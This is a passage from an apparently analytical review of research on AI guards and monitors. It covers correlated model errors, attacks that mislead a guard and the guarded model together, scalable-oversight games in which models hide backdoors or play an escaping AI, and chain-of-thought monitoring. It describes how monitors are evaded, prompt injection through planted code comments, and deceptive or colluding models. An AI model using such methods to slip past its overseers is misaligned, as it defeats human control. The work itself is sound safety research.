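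*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The study used the published answers of 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and 349 on one run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On Helm, pairs of models agreed on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, pairs agreed on 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

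The researchers then estimated how much each shared feature contributed. On Hugging Face, a shared developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared base architecture by about 8. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, expected agreement was 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 14 points higher on Helm, where a shared developer added only 2. More capable models therefore tended to agree more, even when different companies had made them.

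This measure cannot be applied directly to safety classifiers with two labels, because any two that are both wrong must give the same wrong label. Capable models may also converge on the wrong option that is closest to being right, which is a milder failure. A second calculation by Kim and colleagues is more relevant to guards. An average pair of models gave the same wrong answer to about 24% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. The estimates imply that this share was higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, at about 32% on the Helm leaderboard but only 26% on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

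Newer studies find shared errors in very different tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a legal question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that small models share errors too, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 when they estimated unfamiliar quantities. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this correlation.

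### When two models accept the same false claim

Gorbett and colleagues directly measured how many errors a pair of models would let through, which similarity scores do not measure. They tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Each model judged true and false claims from five datasets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, logical inference and the sentiment of film reviews.

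The researchers obtained a text verdict from each model by asking whether a claim was true and reading the probability that the model assigned to "yes". They obtained a second verdict from probes trained on the model's activations. Models tended to say "yes" too often, so 30% of the false claims were initially accepted by both text verdicts in a pair. To compare the two methods fairly, the researchers raised the probability needed for acceptance until each model's text verdicts accepted as many claims as its probe did.

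| Share of false claims | Text verdicts | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap expected from chance | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Extra overlap from correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Both models accept the claim | 13.3% | 9.1% |

The probes reduced false agreement because they were more accurate. Their errors were no less correlated, averaging 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the text verdicts. With a different type of probe, the correlation was 0.12 higher than for the corresponding text verdicts, yet false agreement still fell from 14.5% to 8.8%. Only the probes had been trained on labelled claims, so the gain came from that training rather than from greater capability.

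Two probes disagreed on only about 40% of the inputs that the more accurate probe got wrong. A safeguard that calls in a person whenever two such probes disagree would therefore miss most of the more accurate probe's errors.

Developers usually cannot measure false agreement in real use, because they don't know which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to calculate a minimum without labels. They give each model two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "50 is larger than 60" and "50 is smaller than 60". If both models accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one. For example, if two models judge 100 such pairs, they might both accept the false claim in 10 pairs and also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10. False agreement is then 10%, and developers can calculate without labels that it is at least 6%.

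The other 4 cases remain hidden because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, and without labels its verdicts look just like correct ones. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that typical pairs of text verdicts jointly accepted were false, but the contradictions proved only 2% to 11% false. The minimum also becomes less useful as models become more consistent. If a guard never contradicts itself, the method gives a minimum of zero, however many false claims the guard and the guarded model both accept.

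The best way to find the shared errors was to rank the claims with the more accurate type of probe. This placed a random shared error above a random correct agreement 90% of the time, compared with about 82% for a detector trained on both models' activations to pick out false agreements. The result supports the view that safety mechanisms improve with capability, since a more accurate probe can find mistakes that two weaker ones share. However, the claims came from fixed datasets, and errors may overlap more when one model checks text that another has written.

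### How many votes a panel is worth

If two models share too many errors, a developer might try a larger panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as the correct label.

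To express the panel's independence as a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If *k* votes each have variance *v* and an average correlation of *φ* with one another, the variance of their average is *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)/*k*. The average of *n* independent votes has variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

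The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At the same correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Unanimity was therefore weak evidence that the judges were right. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. The panel was barely more accurate than its best member, at 72.0% against 71.8%. On three other tests, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although a developer would need labelled examples to know which judge was best.

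When the judges were asked to reason before answering, the average correlation rose to 0.46, which reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. So longer reasoning, which made some judges more accurate in earlier experiments, can also lead different models to make the same mistake.

The choice of test may exaggerate the problem. Only 179 of the 1,000 items had agreement from at least 80% of the annotators, so many of the judges' "errors" were minority readings of ambiguous sentences. But on those 179 clearer items, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli also grouped items by difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about them rather than by the models' own mistakes. Difficulty explained less than 14% of the gap between the panel and independent judges in the main test.

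*SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to 21 configurations of judges that checked product descriptions and found that they amounted to about 2.6 effective votes. The panel still outperformed every individual judge, so a low effective number doesn't make a panel useless. But a panel's size is a poor guide to its reliability. Under majority voting, weaker members can also outvote a stronger one. In the test of Colombian law, 15 models voting together were right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

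Guards often follow a different rule, under which one alarm is enough to block an item. The panel then fails only when every member misses, and average correlation can't determine how often that happens. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that groups of three or more models can have identical error rates and identical correlations between every pair, yet fail together at different rates. Suppose that a share *π* of items defeats every model, and that the models otherwise err independently with probability *α*. The probability that all *m* models fail is

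*π* + (1 − *π*)*α*ᵐ

With *π* = 1% and *α* = 5%, two models both fail on about 1.25% of items, and ten models all fail on about 1%. Adding more models cannot bring the rate below 1%.

Chen found a common core of failures among 67 models from 21 providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. All of them failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate that their pairwise correlations predicted. That is only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, at least one model always chose the right option when the questions were multiple-choice, but all of them failed on 10 out of 79 when they had to write their own answers to the same questions. Multiple-choice tests can hide shared failures because, in a large group, some model will usually guess the right option.

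### Guards from different model families

A common precaution is to choose a guard from a different family than the guarded model or the other guards. Errors tend to be less correlated between models from different families, but usually only slightly.

| Study and test | Error correlation within a family | Between families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
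| Kohli, pairs of sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE*, product descriptions | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The gap in *SynthAVE* is larger, perhaps because its configurations included different prompts as well as different models. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs each combined models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the closest, at 0.60. Models with different brand names can also make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection between them.

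Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families hardly changed the number of shared errors. With one type of probe, pairs jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims when the models came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With the other type, pairs from different families shared more errors. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the models' families were a poor guide to how many errors a particular pair shared.

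However, these probes were wrong on roughly a fifth of the claims, and at that error rate chance alone produces much of the overlap. Correlation matters more when guards are accurate. If two guards each miss 5%, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the rate at which both miss by about a quarter, from about 2.0% to 1.5%. Diversity could help more in a strong safeguard than it did in this experiment.

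Chen found that majority votes among three models of unequal quality did worse on average than the best of the three. But when the models were about equally accurate, three different models beat three answers from the single best one by an average of 2.7 points. Combining different kinds of guard may work better still. Anthropic's pairing of a probe with a text classifier missed fewer attacks than two text classifiers did. Gorbett and colleagues' comparison does not contradict this, since they never paired a probe with a text verdict.

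### Higher accuracy against higher correlation

Greater capability thus lowers the joint miss rate by reducing each model's error rate, but it also tends to make the models' errors more correlated, which raises the joint miss rate. The formula shows how much correlation would cancel a given gain in accuracy.

| Miss rate of each model | Error correlation | Both miss | Share of one model's misses that the other catches |
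|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 1.7% | 67% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 5% | 0.73 | 3.7% | 26% |

If both models halve their miss rates, the correlation has to rise from 0.3 to about 0.73 before they miss as many items together as they did at the start. None of the measured differences in correlation between models that differ in accuracy or training is nearly that large. Of the studies here, only the one by Gorbett and colleagues separates the effect of accuracy from that of correlation. Accuracy clearly had the larger effect, even with the type of probe whose errors were more correlated. So the available data suggest that when both models improve, they usually share fewer errors in total on a fixed set of items.

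But the last column can fall even when the system becomes safer. At a miss rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.5, fewer errors get past both models than at the start, but each model catches less than half of what the other misses, down from 63%. The system is safer because the individual models are better, and the second model adds less protection than it did before. A developer who assumes that the models' errors are independent would expect both to miss 0.25% of errors, a tenth of the actual rate.

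The outcome is less certain when only one model improves, for example when a developer upgrades a single guard. In the earlier example, lowering one guard's miss rate from 5% to 3% no longer helped the pair once the correlation passed 0.41. That value is within the range these studies found between model families, and well below the 0.60 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer therefore cannot tell from the new guard's accuracy alone whether the pair has improved, and has to test it on the items that the other guard misses.

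## Inputs that mislead the guard and the guarded model together

To get harmful output from a guarded system, an attacker has to mislead two models with the same text, so that the guarded model complies and the guard lets the exchange pass. Error correlations measure how often two models fail together on items that nobody selected to make both fail, whereas an attacker searches for inputs that do. There are several reasons to expect such inputs to exist.

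### What the two models have in common

Language models learn from much the same web pages, books and code, so their training data has many of the same gaps. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which designs a voting scheme for language models that act as validators, assumes that models of one family can fail identically, and adds that models of different families may still share pretraining sources and weaknesses in following prompts.

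A guard and a guarded model share more of the inputs that mislead them when they are built on the same base model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this problem in software development. If one model writes, reviews and tests a program, a kind of flaw it does not recognise gets into the code, passes the review and never comes up in a test.

Guards can also fail together because they depend on the model they protect. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) studied seven safeguards around a small chat model, five of which worked through the model's own network. One measured the probability the model assigned to a text, two were probes on its activations, and two changed its instructions or its input. These five had little or no training data in common, but an input that put the network into an unusual state could disturb several of them at once. According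 to their summary of earlier research on attacks, an attacker who targets a property shared by several classifiers can defeat them all with the effort of defeating one, and a shared representation is such a property.

Their own measurements were less clear. The safeguards' failures were correlated, but no pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above 0.62, the figure for two separate runs of one attack on the unprotected model. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard, and this accounted for 71% of the association among pairs that did not include a separate guard model. The rest may come from the shared network, but the experiment could not show that it did.

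### Do internal representations grow alike?

Two models from different companies might still share weaknesses if training leads them to similar representations, the patterns of activations that stand for each input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the representations of neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of the world.

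They compared models by their nearest neighbours. Each model places every item, such as an image, at a point in a space of activations, and the researchers look up the *k* items closest to it. For models A and B and *m* items,

overlap = (1/*mk*) · Σᵢ |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)|

where *N*ᴬ(*i*) and *N*ᴮ(*i*) are the neighbours of item *i* in each model, and the bars count the items that appear in both sets. An overlap of 1 means that the models agree on every neighbour. Among 78 image models, those that solved more tasks were more alike. Better language models also agreed more with image models about which captioned images belong together.

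Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different models' representations become similar: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. But the overlap between language and image models reached only 0.16, and they left open whether that is a lot.

Later studies disputed how far the convergence goes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common measures of similarity rise with model size even when two representations are unrelated. One reason is that longer lists of activations look more alike by chance. Another is that researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely. Two models with 40 layers each have 1,600 pairs. After a correction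 for chance similarity, estimated by shuffling which items belonged together, the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were near one another, but not on the distances between them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting a score based on the best match over many layers can remove a real trend. When they compared fixed layers, overall similarity still changed with model size in the original direction, so they consider the question open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the competing measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

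*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), the most relevant study for guards, looked only at language models. It found that the models were most similar in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612, where 1 is identical), so part of the similarity came from their shared network design.

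*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence supports only a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. That is enough to suggest how the same input could mislead a guard and the model it guards. A classifier tends to treat texts with similar representations alike. If both models represent a disguised request much as they represent harmless texts, the guarded model is likely to answer it and the guard is likely to pass it. This holds whether the similarity between the models comes from the world, the training data or the network design. But none of these studies tested guards on hostile inputs, so similar representations are a plausible but undemonstrated cause of shared weaknesses.

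### Four choices of guard

| Guard | What it shares with the guarded model | Main gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, prompted to check | Everything | Understands whatever the guarded model understands | Has the same false beliefs and can excuse its own actions |
| A fine-tuned copy | Pretraining and most of its representations | The same understanding, plus training for the task | Keeps the gaps left by pretraining and needs a lot of compute |
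| A probe | The activations themselves | Needs very little compute | An input that distorts the activations distorts its evidence |
| A model from another family | Much of the training data and often the network design | Has its own weights and activations | May understand less, and may share errors anyway |

Khullar and colleagues show how one input can mislead a model and then mislead it again when it acts as its own checker. They planted comments in code that told a model to write something insecure, kept the cases in which it obeyed, and asked it to review the result. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the insecure code when it appeared as the model's own work than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Ratings of whether code worked also became less reliable. A working solution outranked a faulty one 99% of the time in a new conversation, compared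 with 89% when the model rated its code in the same response that produced it. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently help. A fresh conversation avoids this leniency, but the checker still shares all the guarded model's false beliefs, and it will read the planted comments again if they are part of what it reviews.

A fine-tuned copy of the guarded model can at least learn from examples that misled the original. However, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* notes that a monitor as capable as the guarded model can double the compute needed. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by making a classifier from the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4, and using it only to label training examples for a probe. It is less certain how much a copy's errors differ from the original's. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, cites an experiment by Koran and colleagues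 with twelve monitors built from GPT-4.1-mini through different prompts and fine-tuning. Of the varied groups of five monitors, 94.6% did better than a single call to the larger GPT-4.1, which cost about the same. Versions of one model can therefore fail on different items. But another company's model had written the code in Koran's test set, so the result doesn't show how well a copy checks its original.

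An attack's chance of misleading both a model and its probe depends heavily on whether the attacker targets the probe. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes a probe that reads the activations of the model Beam. It caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces of agents' records, while a text monitor built from another company's model, Kimi K3, caught 72.7%. The probe had learned from over a million labelled pieces, which may explain much of its lead. The team also replayed attacks that people had written against Beam. About 8.3% of them succeeded, but only 0.56% of all the attacks succeeded without the probe flagging them. The probe missed about 7% of the attacks that misled Beam, roughly the same share as it missed of harmful pieces in general, so reading Beam's activations did not visibly make it share Beam's mistakes.

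In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the attackers knew about the probe. The probe was much simpler, and on ordinary prompts it scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one 93% of the time. It blocked none of the attacked prompts, because the attack had moved their scores into the range of harmless text.

A guard from another model family avoids that problem, since distorting the guarded model's activations does not directly affect the guard's. In ordinary tests, however, using a different family has helped little. Jha had 24 monitors from nine families search for backdoors in code. When two possible partners for a monitor were equally capable, choosing the one from another family did not improve detection. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested judges that decide whether to block an agent's actions and also found no clear advantage in combining judges from different companies.

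### A weak region behind a good average

Suppose that the guarded model and the guard each miss 1% of harmful inputs, independently of each other, except in a weak region that holds 1% of all harmful inputs. There, each misses 90%, again independently. The average rate at which both miss is

0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.9² = 0.0082

or about 0.8%. In a test with 1,000 random harmful inputs, a developer would see about eight joint misses and might be satisfied. An attacker who finds the weak region succeeds 81% of the time.

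Average miss rates and error correlations reveal little about which inputs mislead both models. Each model misses 1.9% of harmful inputs on average, and their errors have a correlation of 0.42, well within the range that researchers have measured between ordinary pairs of models. Two pairs of guards can have this same correlation even if one pair's joint misses are spread across all kinds of input and nearly all of the other's fall on one kind. The difference hardly matters for careless users, but an attacker can reliably exploit only the second pair.

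Greater capability could shrink the region of inputs that mislead both models without lowering the success rate of attacks within it. If the region held 0.1% of harmful inputs instead of 1%, the average joint miss rate would fall ninefold, to 0.09%. Someone trying inputs at random would then need about 1,100 attempts for a first success instead of about 120, but anyone who already knew the region would still succeed 81% of the time.

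The numbers are invented, but universal jailbreaks behave much like such regions, and the UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Random sampling will rarely find a small region, so a developer has to search for inputs that mislead both the guard and the guarded model.

### Guards that understand less than the guarded model

Using a guard that is very different from the guarded model can help avoid shared weaknesses. But if the guard is different because it is weaker, an attacker can hide a request in a form that only the guarded model can follow.

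Long texts are a simple example. *LongGuard* (2026) placed harmful passages in long inputs and tested 15 guards. WildGuard and ShieldGemma failed altogether, and three others tended to miss passages in the middle, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard performed well. If the guarded model can read the whole document, it can act on a passage its guard has overlooked. Even a probe, which has access to everything the guarded model computes, can have this problem. Google's researchers found that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones, and improved them by using the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average.

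The gap was also wide in Jha's test, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the backdoors and every monitor was a smaller, weaker model. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.05 and perfect detection scores 1, the monitors scored between 0.028 and 0.803, and six of the 24 did no better than chance. The largest monitor, with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.166, so a developer cannot close the gap just by choosing a larger monitor.

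A guard closer in capability to the guarded model closes the comprehension gap, but it may have more weaknesses in common with that model. Jha's results bear directly on this. The better a monitor was at finding backdoors, the more its scores agreed with those of the other monitors (a rank correlation of 0.84). To see why, Jha modelled monitor *m*'s suspicion of item *i* as

*s*ₘ(*i*) = *λ*ₘ*d*(*i*) + *e*ₘ(*i*)

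where *d*(*i*) is how easy the backdoor is to detect, *λ*ₘ is how closely the monitor follows that, and *e*ₘ(*i*) is the monitor's own error. Skilled monitors agreed more because they all responded to *d*(*i*). The correlation between their own errors did not rise with skill.

This is partly reassuring, since skilled monitors often agree because they are right. But a backdoor that every monitor finds hard has a low *d*(*i*), so the model includes the shared blind spot in that item-level term and not in the error term. The result therefore doesn't rule out that better monitors share more weak regions. A pair's advantage over its better member also shrank as the monitors became more skilled.

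### Making the failures differ

A developer can use a capable guard and a different one together. In the weak region, for example, the developer could add a weaker guard that misses only 1% of the inputs. If this guard cannot read a certain cipher, in which the guarded model answers half of the harmful requests, the developer still has the capable guard, which reads the cipher and misses 1% of those requests.

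| Where the attacker aims | Success against the capable guard | Success against the weaker guard | Success against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared weak region | 81% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| The cipher | 0.5% | 50% | 0.5% |

Each guard has a large weak region, which the other covers. Adding more guards with the same weak region would help far less. A second one would lower the attacker's success there from 81% to 73%, and it would take 42 more to bring it below 1%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, conclude more generally that a safety technique that fails in unusual ways can deserve priority over a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

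It is hard to find a guard that differs enough from the model it guards, and using a model from another company has not been enough. A more direct approach is to give each guard different evidence. A monitor that is given an agent's actions but not the web page the agent read cannot be misled by instructions planted on that page. It also lacks context that may show why an action is harmful, so it works best alongside a monitor that is given everything.

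The UK AI Security Institute's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor et al., 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 experts, recommends combining monitors of reasoning, monitors of actions and probes, and keeping some of this evidence out of training. A model trained against one monitor may learn to satisfy it, and another monitor can reveal this only if it is unlikely to fail for the same reasons. Google's pairing of a probe with a Gemini model illustrates the benefit of using different evidence. The probe decided clear cases and passed fewer than 10% of inputs to Gemini, and together they missed fewer attacks than Gemini alone. However, Google's researchers warn that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

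Some checks need no language model. Yang combined language-model judges with 174 fixed rules for detecting dangerous patterns in an agent's proposed actions, and tested them on 560 actions that should have been blocked.

| Pair | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

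The rules were less accurate than the judge they replaced, yet the pair let through only a quarter as many harmful actions after the change. A check's accuracy alone was a poor guide to what it would add. When Yang gave the rules a supplement for cloud services, the rules' own miss rate fell by 20%, but every group of three judges had already caught all the actions that the supplement newly caught.

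The comprehension gap is widest for fixed rules, which missed 52.9% of a set of unfamiliar actions. Nobody in this experiment tried to evade the rules either, and someone who knows them can write an action that matches none. A restriction that doesn't depend on reading text, such as denying an agent the password to a database, is harder to evade through clever wording, but it also blocks legitimate work with that database.

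Limiting attempts makes a weak region harder to find. In tests of Beam without the new probe, an automated attacker achieved half of 100 harmful objectives within 30 queries each, and 84% within 256. In the invented example, a limit of ten random attempts would keep the chance of any success to about 8%, or to 0.9% if the region were ten times smaller. But the limit offers little protection against someone who has learned about the region elsewhere, because their first attempt has an 81% chance of succeeding.

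## Tests of oversight when the overseer and the overseen both improve

Most of the experiments so far changed either the overseer or the model it oversees, but in real use both improve. A monitor that becomes twice as good at spotting sabotage catches no more of it if the agents it watches become twice as good at hiding it. Whether oversight keeps up therefore depends on the capability gap (the difference in general capability between the two models) and on how much general capability helps each side.

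In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured both the overseer and the overseen by having language models play games in which one player tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess.

### What a rating gap means

Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players. If the overseer has rating *G* and its opponent has rating *H*, the overseer wins with probability

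1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the overseer has a 50% chance of winning. If the overseer is 400 points weaker, the exponent is 1 and its chance is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. With a 200-point gap the chance is 24%, and with an 800-point gap it is 1%. If both players gain 300 points, the chance stays the same.

Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, because a model that is good at deceiving is not necessarily good at detecting deception. They measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the answers of competing chatbots. A gap of 400 points there means that voters prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven.

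### From general capability to skill at oversight

The researchers expected skill at any one game to follow a curve with two plateaus. Below some level of general capability, *g*₁, a model cannot play the game properly and its rating stays at a floor, *E*₁. Between *g*₁ and a higher level, *g*₂, extra capability raises the rating along a straight line. Above *g*₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows, so further capability adds nothing. As a formula, with *m* as the slope of the line,

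*E*(*g*) = *E*₁ + *m* · (min(max(*g*, *g*₁), *g*₂) − *g*₁)

All three parts appear in a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The winning strategy is to bring the count to 1, 6, 11 or 16, because whatever the other player adds next, you can add enough to make the two moves total 5. Models wrote programs to play the game, and the ratings roughly followed the curve, levelling off once models had found this strategy.

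The slopes determine whether oversight keeps up without extra work. Suppose each point of general capability adds *a* points to the overseer's rating and *b* points to the opponent's. If both models gain *x* points of general capability, the capability gap stays the same, but the overseer's rating relative to the opponent's changes by (*a* − *b*)*x* points. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3, a shared gain of 200 points moves an overseer from 400 points behind to 300 behind and raises its chance of winning from 9% to 15%. With the slopes exchanged, the same gain leaves the overseer 500 points behind and lowers its chance to 5%.

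### Four oversight games

| Game | Overseer | Opponent | Which side general capability helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers, who discuss and vote on whom to eliminate | One secret Mafia member among them | Both, but the villagers more |
| Debate | A judge, who reads the arguments and picks an answer | Two debaters on opposite sides | The judge |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer, who inspects a program | A programmer, who hides a backdoor in it | Both, but the programmer much more |
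| Wargames | A monitor at an imaginary AI company | The company's AI system, which tries to escape | The monitor |

In three of the four games, the overseer's slope was steeper, which is evidence for automatic improvement. The exception was Backdoor Code, the game most similar to monitoring coding agents.

In this exception, a programmer won only if its backdoor passed the program's ordinary tests, produced a wrong output on a chosen input and escaped the reviewer's notice. More capable programmers met the first two conditions more often, but their working backdoors were no more likely to deceive the reviewer. This makes the exception less worrying, since the programmers' advantage should stop growing once nearly all their backdoors work, unless they learn to hide them better. The backdoors were also simpler than real ones and often obvious to people.

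In Wargames, one language model played an AI system trying to escape, while another narrated events over five simulated months and decided whether it had succeeded. More capable models were barely better at escaping, perhaps because they all tried similar strategies. A model may behave very differently when it plays an escaping AI in a story than when it tries to escape from a real computer, so this result is weak evidence of how skill at real escapes will develop.

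### Chains of overseers

A weak overseer might be able to oversee a much stronger model with help from models in between. In nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger model, and so on up to the target model. Each step is easier than overseeing the target directly, but every step has to succeed.

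The simplest case shows when this helps. Suppose that a point of general capability adds one rating point on either side, that the overseer has an advantage of *A* rating points over an opponent of equal capability, and that a chain of *n* equal steps has to cross a total gap of *D* points. At each step the opponent is *D*/*n* − *A* points ahead, so the probability that the whole chain succeeds is

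[1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400))]ⁿ

For a gap of 1,000 points, this gives:

| Number of steps | Overseer has a 600-point advantage | Neither side has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.32% |
| 2 | 41% | 0.28% |
| 3 | 56% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 58% | 0.004% |

Chaining oversight through intermediate models helps a great deal, up to a point, but only if the game already favours the overseer. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in an even game, because each additional step adds another chance to fail without making the steps easy enough to compensate.

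The researchers then used the ratings from the four games to estimate the best possible chain's chance of success at a gap of 400 points. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and they were generally lower for larger gaps.

These numbers are easy to over-interpret because nobody ran the chains. The estimates multiply results from single games as if each step were independent, and they assume that the lines continue without reaching a plateau. The Backdoor Code figure seems especially dependent on the assumption that there is no plateau. In the games, even the strongest programmers beat the weakest reviewers only about half the time, so a 10% success rate for the reviewer requires a steep line to continue well beyond the tested models. If the line flattens once most backdoors work, 10% is too low.

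Other assumptions are too optimistic. The calculation treats a model that loses a game as safe to oversee the next model, but catching a model's backdoor doesn't make the model honest. A deceptive model that passes one step becomes the overseer for the next and may let its successor through. The players were also told to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might be better at it.

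Even a fairly reliable chain would wear out if developers had to repeat the process for every generation of models. With a probability *q* that a chain fails, the number of generations after which the chance of an unbroken record drops to one half is

log(1/2) / log(1 − *q*)

At *q* = 10%, this is fewer than seven generations.

### Why debate behaves differently

In most oversight games, the overseer loses whatever the opponent gains. In a debate, one debater argues for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, so greater skill at arguing strengthens both. The judge's task need not become harder as the debaters improve, and a rebuttal may expose a flaw that the judge would never have found. This is why the debaters' ratings stayed flat on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while judges did better as their own capability rose. Results were similar on two other question sets.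 On a fourth, BoolQ, capability made little difference for debaters or judges.

Kenton and colleagues tested weak judges on strong debaters in 2024, and Engels and colleagues modelled their debates on that study. The debaters argue over three rounds, and the judge cannot see the article that contains the answer. This imitates an overseer who knows less than the models it oversees. The 2024 study and one by Khan and colleagues found that interaction with a stronger model can make the judge more accurate, but this earlier work compared only a few models.

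At a gap of 400 points, debate's success rate of 51.7% was only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half of the time. The success rates in the other three games were much lower, but random players almost never win those games. Encouragingly, judges improved with capability and debaters did not, so a developer who upgrades both should get better verdicts, provided that the judge doesn't fall far behind.

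Debate also depends on the debaters genuinely opposing each other, but two advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. Some false answers may also be easier to defend than true ones. Even without deception, if both debaters hold the same false belief, neither will point it out, and the debater assigned to the true answer may argue for it badly.

### Reading an agent's reasoning

An agent that works for hours on a coding project has no opponent to expose its mistakes, but its monitor may be able to read the agent's written reasoning, which is almost as useful. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so for a long calculation or plan it usually has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The monitor can then read a plan that it could never have worked out itself. This narrows the comprehension gap and is the main reason a weaker model has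 been able to monitor a stronger one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* stresses that written reasoning can reveal an intention to misbehave, which actions alone may not.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) divide the monitorability of a model's written reasoning into two properties. Legibility means that a person can follow the reasoning. Coverage means that the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. The researchers wrote a prompt that lets any capable language model score both properties, and checked that the scores fell when they deliberately damaged the reasoning. In October 2025, several frontier models scored high on both properties when working on difficult benchmarks. The test measures how models reason by default, and the researchers say that it cannot replace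 tests of models that try to evade monitoring.

A more capable monitor can make up for some loss of legibility because it can follow terse or technical reasoning. It cannot read reasoning the agent never wrote down, although it may still infer some of it from the agent's actions.

An invented example shows how a monitor can improve while oversight gets worse. Let *c* be the share of misbehaviour that the agent's reasoning gives away. The monitor catches a share *r* of these cases and a smaller share *s* of the rest, for which it has only the actions. In total it catches

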